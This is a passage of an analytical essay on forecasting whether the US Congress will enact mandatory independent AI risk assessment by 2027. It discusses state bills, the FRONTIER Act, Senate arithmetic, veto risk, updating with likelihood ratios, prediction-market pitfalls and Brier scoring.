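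Some patterns still deserve weight because each has a plausible explanation. A governor's specific objection to a bill is informative because the governor can act on it alone. Officials' objections are more informative when they criticise the text under consideration, as Newsom's and Hochul's did, than when they repeat existing policy, as the Commission's spokesperson did. An official's position is less informative when many people share the decision. Cruz said that President Trump had called the moratorium compromise "a terrific agreement", but it collapsed within hours.

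Division within the industry also deserves some weight, though the evidence is thinner. Anthropic's lukewarm letter didn't save SB 1047, and its full endorsement of SB 53 came when that bill was already doing well. A bigger change between the two bills was that businesses outside technology stopped objecting. They did so after Wiener dropped most of what they had objected to, so opposition was smaller partly because the bill was narrower.

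The most consistent pattern in the three state bills is dilution. SB 1047 lost its regulatory division and some of its enforcement powers before it reached the governor, SB 53 started from a narrower design, and RAISE lost most of its penalties after it had passed. Both legislatures voted to bar companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the governors kept that ban from becoming law.

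## Turning the indicators into a forecast

In June 2026, 71% of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that they supported a bill requiring safety tests before companies release AI models, but the chance that Congress enacts anything like it by the end of 2027 is probably between 10% and 25%. Turning poll results into a forecast requires a question whose outcome can be checked, a base rate for how often similar bills pass, and a close look at the few people who can stop a bill.

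### A question that someone can settle

"Will Congress require safety testing of AI?" is too vague to forecast, because two people could read the same law and disagree about the answer. One of the main federal bills, the FRONTIER Act, shows the problem. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It covers models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the duties grow with the company, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

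- Every developer of such a model would publish a report on its capabilities and risks.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual outside audit of whether they follow it.
- Developers with revenue above $5 billion that spent at least $10 billion would also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

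None of these duties requires a model to pass a test before release. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Forecasters might disagree about whether the outside body's judgement counts as safety testing.

A workable version would be "By 31 December 2027, will there be a federal law that requires the developer of at least one AI model above 10²⁶ operations to undergo an independent assessment of catastrophic risk, with a penalty for refusing?" The FRONTIER Act as introduced would count, but a law like California's SB 53, which requires disclosure without audits, would not. The question should also state that provisions inside larger laws count, and that executive orders and voluntary agreements don't. The text of public laws on Congress.gov can settle the question, with a named person to rule on unclear cases.

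A forecast question also needs a carefully chosen deadline, and it should specify whether the law must be enacted or in force by then. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its main rules, so if Trump signed it in October 2027, no assessment would happen until 2028. Even one day can change the result. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill. The House voted to override the veto on 28 December and the Senate on 1 January 2021, so a question with a 31 December deadline would have resolved "no" even though the bill became law the next day.

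### How often bills become law

GovTrack, a website that follows Congress, calculated that about 11% of bills in the 2011–2013 Congress got past committee and about 3% became law. So roughly one in four bills that cleared committee became law. The share of all bills that become law has since fallen to under 2%, with 274 laws from roughly 16,000 bills in the 2023–2024 Congress.

Recent AI bills have followed the usual pattern. The House Science Committee approved 11 bills from a bipartisan AI package in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was further behind. It was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan listed no action in the weeks after (*US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in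 December.

These rates are for individual bills, but a policy has better odds than any one bill that contains it, because members introduce several versions of the same idea and leaders fold some of them into larger laws. The political scientist Sarah Binder counted issues instead of bills, using New York Times editorials to decide which ones were prominent. In the worst recent Congresses, about three-quarters of prominent issues ended in stalemate, so about one in four succeeded.

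AI safety is prominent now, so Binder's class fits it better than the class of all bills. But one in four is too high for this question, because Congress could legislate on AI without requiring outside assessments, and the deadline falls only halfway through the new Congress. The 2023–2024 Congress enacted only 34 of its 274 laws in its first year. Allowing for both, 10% is a fair starting point, though 5% or 15% would also be defensible.

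### Who can stop it

By 1 December, Democrats had a 56–44 majority in the Senate and at least a 259–173 majority in the House for the Congress that meets in January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. The three undecided House races appear to be the Minnesota recount and two Louisiana runoffs listed in The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). The 56 senators include two independents who sit with the Democrats, as Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment* notes.

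Committee chairs come first, and they look much friendlier to AI rules than before. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework that includes independent audits before release, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*. In June, when Republicans ran the committee, a Semafor reporter asked her whether Congress could pass something in 2026, and she answered, "It's June" (*AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*). House chairs may cause more delay. Some incoming chairs have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees, and even a chair who wants AI rules can slow down a bill that another committee wrote.

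The next step is to estimate whether a bill can get the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate. If all 56 members of the majority vote to end debate, supporters need four Republicans. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Senate has fewest split delegations since direct elections began* (2026) lists ten states with one senator from each party. Some of the four could come from those states, since Republicans there represent voters who also chose a Democrat. Josh Hawley of Missouri, who has proposed legal liability for AI developers, may be another candidate, though he isn't in that group if both of Missouri's senators are Republicans. The Senate can still reach 60 when a bill has something for both parties. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on building permits and data centers' energy costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New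 Congress* (2026).

Republican senators feel less pressure on AI from their own voters than Democrats do. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Supporters also can't count on all 56. Democrats agree on guardrails but differ on licensing, liability and taxes, and a bill strict enough to satisfy a member who wants AI development paused could lose a moderate.

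Before the election, President Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress. On 20 November he said he might work with Democrats on health care, and two days later he wrote that working with Chuck Schumer as majority leader would be very hard. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December. On AI, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. None of these remarks is about a particular safety bill, so they are weaker evidence of how he would act on one than Newsom's criticism was for SB 1047.

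An override would take 67 senators if all 100 vote, so 11 Republicans would have to join the Democrats. If every Republican from the ten split states did so, the override would still be one vote short. The House would need 290 votes, including about 31 Republicans. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode only one of those vetoes, on the 2020 defence bill.

Judging by that example, the most likely way around a hostile president is to put AI rules into a bill that Congress passes every year, such as the defence bill or a spending bill. A president has much more to lose by vetoing one of these than by vetoing an AI bill. Democrats could also end the filibuster for ordinary bills by simple majority, but that would remove only the 60-vote hurdle, not the veto.

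### Two readings of the same 56 seats

On the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) argued in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Democrats had called AI a priority and, with such large majorities, had less need to compromise. The four Republican votes needed would be easier to find because the party's losses would embolden its members to defy Trump. Members of Congress would also fear the industry's super PACs less. Trump might blame his advisers for the defeat, and AI companies preparing for a Democratic president in 2028 would soften their opposition. Hashim expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models.

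Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the opposing case in a statement to NDTV Profit, arguing that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and that supporters should therefore build a broad coalition. The network benefits if legislators believe that nothing can pass without its allies, but Hunt is right about the 60 votes, and Hashim uses the same number.

They disagree about whether four Republicans will vote for a *stronger* bill, and the FRONTIER Act is an early test of that. The July version had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, all in the House (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It offered companies a single national standard in place of new state rules on catastrophic risk. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, called it "not perfect" but wanted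 a bill that Trump would sign.

After the election, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Broadband Breakfast reported that the new outline would let stronger state laws survive. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) adds that the bill would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies, require developers to report near misses and let the government pause a model when its developer fails to control a catastrophic risk. Obernolte had not signed on by 1 December. Each change makes the bill more valuable to safety advocates but probably makes the fourth Republican harder to find.

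The parties' incentives matter too. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* predicted that an earlier draft would stall because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterms and Republican leaders were sceptical. With a presidential election in 2028, Republicans may now be the ones reluctant to give their opponents a win.

### The White House Accord as a substitute

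Trump may also think he has already dealt with the issue. The White House Accord he signed in September covers some of the same ground as the FRONTIER Act, including outside audits. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary 30-day government review of new models before release. The accord is voluntary, so it can't count as a "yes" on the forecasting question, but it could raise or lower the chance of a law.

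The companies' voluntary agreement to audits gives Trump a reason to refuse a bill and Republican senators a reason to cite when voting no. But companies already paying for audits would lose less from a law requiring them, and might welcome one that also bound competitors who hadn't signed. If a signatory publicly broke its promise, the argument that voluntary rules are enough would weaken. Until there is evidence of how the companies behave, a forecaster could reasonably leave the probability unchanged.

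Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will investigate, fund, delay and decline, but is unlikely to enact a different AI policy without Trump's signature. So the voluntary arrangements will probably stay in place at least until the question is settled.

### Updating with odds

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. To update the odds that a law will pass, a forecaster estimates how probable a piece of evidence would be if the law were going to pass, and how probable it would be if the law were going to fail. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. All inputs below are illustrative.

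A new national poll showing 70% support for mandatory testing should barely change the forecast, because polls have found similar support whether AI bills were advancing or stuck. If such a poll would appear 95% of the time when the law passes and 90% of the time when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, which raises a 10% forecast to 10.5%. A poll showing only 30% support would be much more informative because it would be a surprise.

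Suppose that large Democratic majorities are twice as common in the worlds where the law passes. The ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 9, and the forecast rises to 18%. Trump's position on a specific text could then move it much further:

| What Trump does by mid-2027 | Chance if the law will pass | Chance if it won't | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to sign a bill that would count | 60% | 5% | 12 | 73% |
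| Takes no clear position | 30% | 45% | 0.67 | 13% |
| Threatens to veto it | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 4% |

If a promise would often come before a law, the lack of one by the middle of the year is also a reason to lower the forecast for a law.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps a bill must get through is a useful check on this. Suppose the House has a 70% chance of passing a bill that would count, and the Senate then has a 40% chance of passing it. Suppose also that a bill passed by both has a 50% chance of being signed by Trump or enacted over his veto, and that a bill enacted either way has an 80% chance of becoming law on time with the assessment requirement intact. The product is 11%, fairly close to the 10% starting point and below the 18%.

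If four Republican senators publicly committed to the text, the Senate step might rise from 40% to 90%, and the whole forecast from 11% to 25%. No plausible poll could raise the forecast that much. Someone who shares Hashim's optimism might put the Senate step at 60% and the Trump step at 70%, which gives a forecast of 24%. Each of the four steps would need a chance of about 85% for the forecast to exceed 50%.

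The steps aren't independent, so each step's probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Trump is more likely to sign a bill that has won over several Republican senators than a bill picked at random, so basing the probability of his signature on his attitude to Democratic bills in general would make it too low.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only when each piece of evidence adds new information. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and finds five encouraging signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2: the size of the majority, a hopeful newsletter, a law firm's note to its clients, a rise in a betting price and a senator's victory speech. Multiplying by 2 five times turns odds of 1 to 9 into 32 to 9, or 78%. But if all five reflect the same election result, they should count once, and the forecast is 18%.

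Polls can also be double-counted, because several outlets may report the same survey, as happened with the midterm exit poll. Some of a coalition's endorsers may also be its donors, so counting both can count the same support twice. A base rate may already reflect some of the evidence. For example, Binder's reference class consists of prominent issues, so anyone who starts from its base rate shouldn't raise the forecast because AI is prominent.

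A good test is to ask how surprising the second sign would be to someone who already knew the first. After a Democratic landslide, a Democratic chair promising AI hearings would not be surprising, but a Republican senator cosponsoring the rewritten FRONTIER Act would be very surprising.

### Prediction markets and forecasting sites

On a prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, a "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 12 cents suggests traders put the chance at about 12%. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts without betting, and Manifold uses play money.

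Prediction market prices are less exact for unlikely events more than a year away. A "no" contract that pays $1 in 13 months ties up the buyer's money until then. If a safe savings account would earn 4% a year, even a buyer who is certain the law will fail shouldn't pay more than about 96 cents, unless the market pays interest. "Yes" could therefore trade at 4 cents when the law has no chance of passing. An error of 4 percentage points is large when the true chance is around 10%.

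Prediction markets on legislation are often thinly traded. If the best offer to buy is 8 cents and the best offer to sell is 16, a last price of 12 may reflect one small trade from a week earlier, and a few hundred dollars could move the price. A forecaster should check the gap between the two offers and the amount of money behind them before using the price.

Someone also has to decide how each market's question resolves. In March 2025 Polymarket settled a question on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump as "yes", although Ukraine and the United States had not signed one. Holders of a particular digital token vote on Polymarket's disputed questions, and one holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes in that dispute. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against users' expectations but gave no refunds.

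Forecasting questions about AI law can also lead to disputes over what counts. In 2024, Manifold's users traded on whether SB 1047 would become law, a question that was easy to settle because it concerned one bill, one governor and one deadline. "Will Congress regulate AI?" is much harder to settle. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. A trader could plausibly argue that it counts, though it has nothing to do with testing powerful models.

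A prediction-market price is best treated as another person's forecast. Traders have seen the polls, the seat totals and the news about Obernolte, so multiplying the price into odds that already include this evidence would count it twice. If a well-traded price is far from a forecaster's own number, it is more useful to look for what the traders may know.

### Keeping score

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a set of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

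Suppose ten AI bills are pending and one becomes law:

- Someone who gives every bill 10%, the base rate, scores 0.09.
- Someone who uses the range of groups behind each bill, and gives the successful one 40% and the others 10%, scores 0.045.
- Someone who follows the polls and gives every bill 70% scores 0.45.
- Someone who gives every bill zero scores 0.10, slightly worse than the base rate, despite being right about nine bills out of ten.

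The same arithmetic can rank indicators. For each bill, a forecaster would write down a base-rate forecast, then adjust it separately for the polls, the money, the coalition and the decision-makers' statements. After enough bills have passed or died, the most useful indicator is the one whose forecasts improve most on the base rate. Each entry needs the date, the version of the text and the exact question, because revising a forecast after the news comes out invalidates the test.

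Congress will produce too few results to score the indicators, since it may vote on only one or two serious AI safety bills before 2029. State legislatures are a better source. At the 12% enactment rate that CCIA's count implies, a random sample of 100 state AI bills would include about 12 that became law. The sample has to come from the bills introduced at the start of a session, before anyone knows which will become famous. Even with 100 bills, a gap of 0.01 between two indicators' scores could easily be due to chance, so a reliable ranking would probably take several sessions.
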